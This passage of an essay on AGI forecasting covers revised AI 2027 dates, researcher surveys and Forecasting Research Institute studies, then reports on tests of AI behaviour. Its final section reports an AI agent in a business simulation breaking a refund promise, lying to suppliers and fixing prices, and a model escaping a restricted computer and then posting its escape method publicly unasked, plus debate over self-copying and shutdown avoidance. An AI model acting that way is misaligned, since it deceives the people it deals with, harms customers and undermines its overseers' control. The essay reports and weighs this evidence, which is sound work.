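In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030. The next month the group published a new forecasting model with later dates. They explained that they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could fully automate programming. In April 2026, after AI systems had improved at programming faster than they expected, they moved their dates about a year and a half earlier.

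Religious groups that revised a date usually waited until it had passed. The *AI 2027* group revised theirs in advance, moving it both later and earlier, and published their reasons, as a forecaster responding to evidence should. They have not yet faced the harder test of seeing the date pass, because 2027 has not arrived.

Readers may have been less careful than the authors. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* agreed that planning for early dates might make sense, but doubted that this was why forecasts of early dates spread more easily than forecasts of later ones. A forecast can also influence the people it describes. *Everyone has a plan until they get social pressure* recounts how its writer asked staff at Anthropic to promise not to treat the dates in *AI 2027* as a target. They replied with reasons why this would not happen, which worried the writer more.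 The writer admitted not knowing whether the request had been unfair to them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) records that, in larger surveys, the median date AI researchers gave for AGI moved from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047, in a survey from 2023. The paper leaves open whether the researchers were responding to real progress or repeating an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. Habit alone should have kept the date about the same number of years away, but the gap fell from more than 40 years to 24, though 24 years is within the habitual range.

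The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress. The experts included specialists in climate, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so the results don't compare believers with sceptics. But the underestimates count against the simple explanation that excitement led forecasters to expect too much of AI.

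The Forecasting Research Institute has since started a panel that questions the same people repeatedly for three years. It corrected its report on one early question after a blogger found an error, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the summer of 2025 with their answers nine months later. They rated how much AI would change society by 2040 on a scale that runs up to 10, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, although the institute's earlier debate had hardly moved them.

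The panel follows people's beliefs over time but reports nothing about their desire for status. Berg and colleagues measured personality, including attitudes to risk and self-control, but only once, and they list no scale for status. No published study seems to have measured status motives among people who argue about AI and then followed their beliefs. The panel could come close by adding a short questionnaire on the desire for respect and influence. The data could then show whether people who want these more are slower to change their forecasts when the evidence goes against their side.

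### How the machines behaved

Tests of AI systems provide evidence that doesn't depend on any forecaster's motives. On 8 May 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results. The model succeeded 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.1 hours. Around the same time, the panel forecast the best result by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The model had almost reached that level with more than seven months left in the year.

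Other tests look at what models do without being told to behave badly. In February 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business and told it to do whatever it took to make money. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, lied to suppliers, and agreed on prices with competitors. It seems to have noticed that the business was a simulation, so it might treat real customers differently.

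In April Anthropic described a test in which a researcher told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to break out of a restricted computer and send him a message. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic has reasons both to hide such an incident and to advertise how capable its models are, so outsiders have to take more on trust than with tests that other organisations ran.

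The people in the 2023 debate had said beforehand what kind of test would matter to them. One of the most informative questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would show by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics put little weight on theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of such abilities would change their estimates. The concerned group said they would worry less if several more years of progress produced no such demonstrations.
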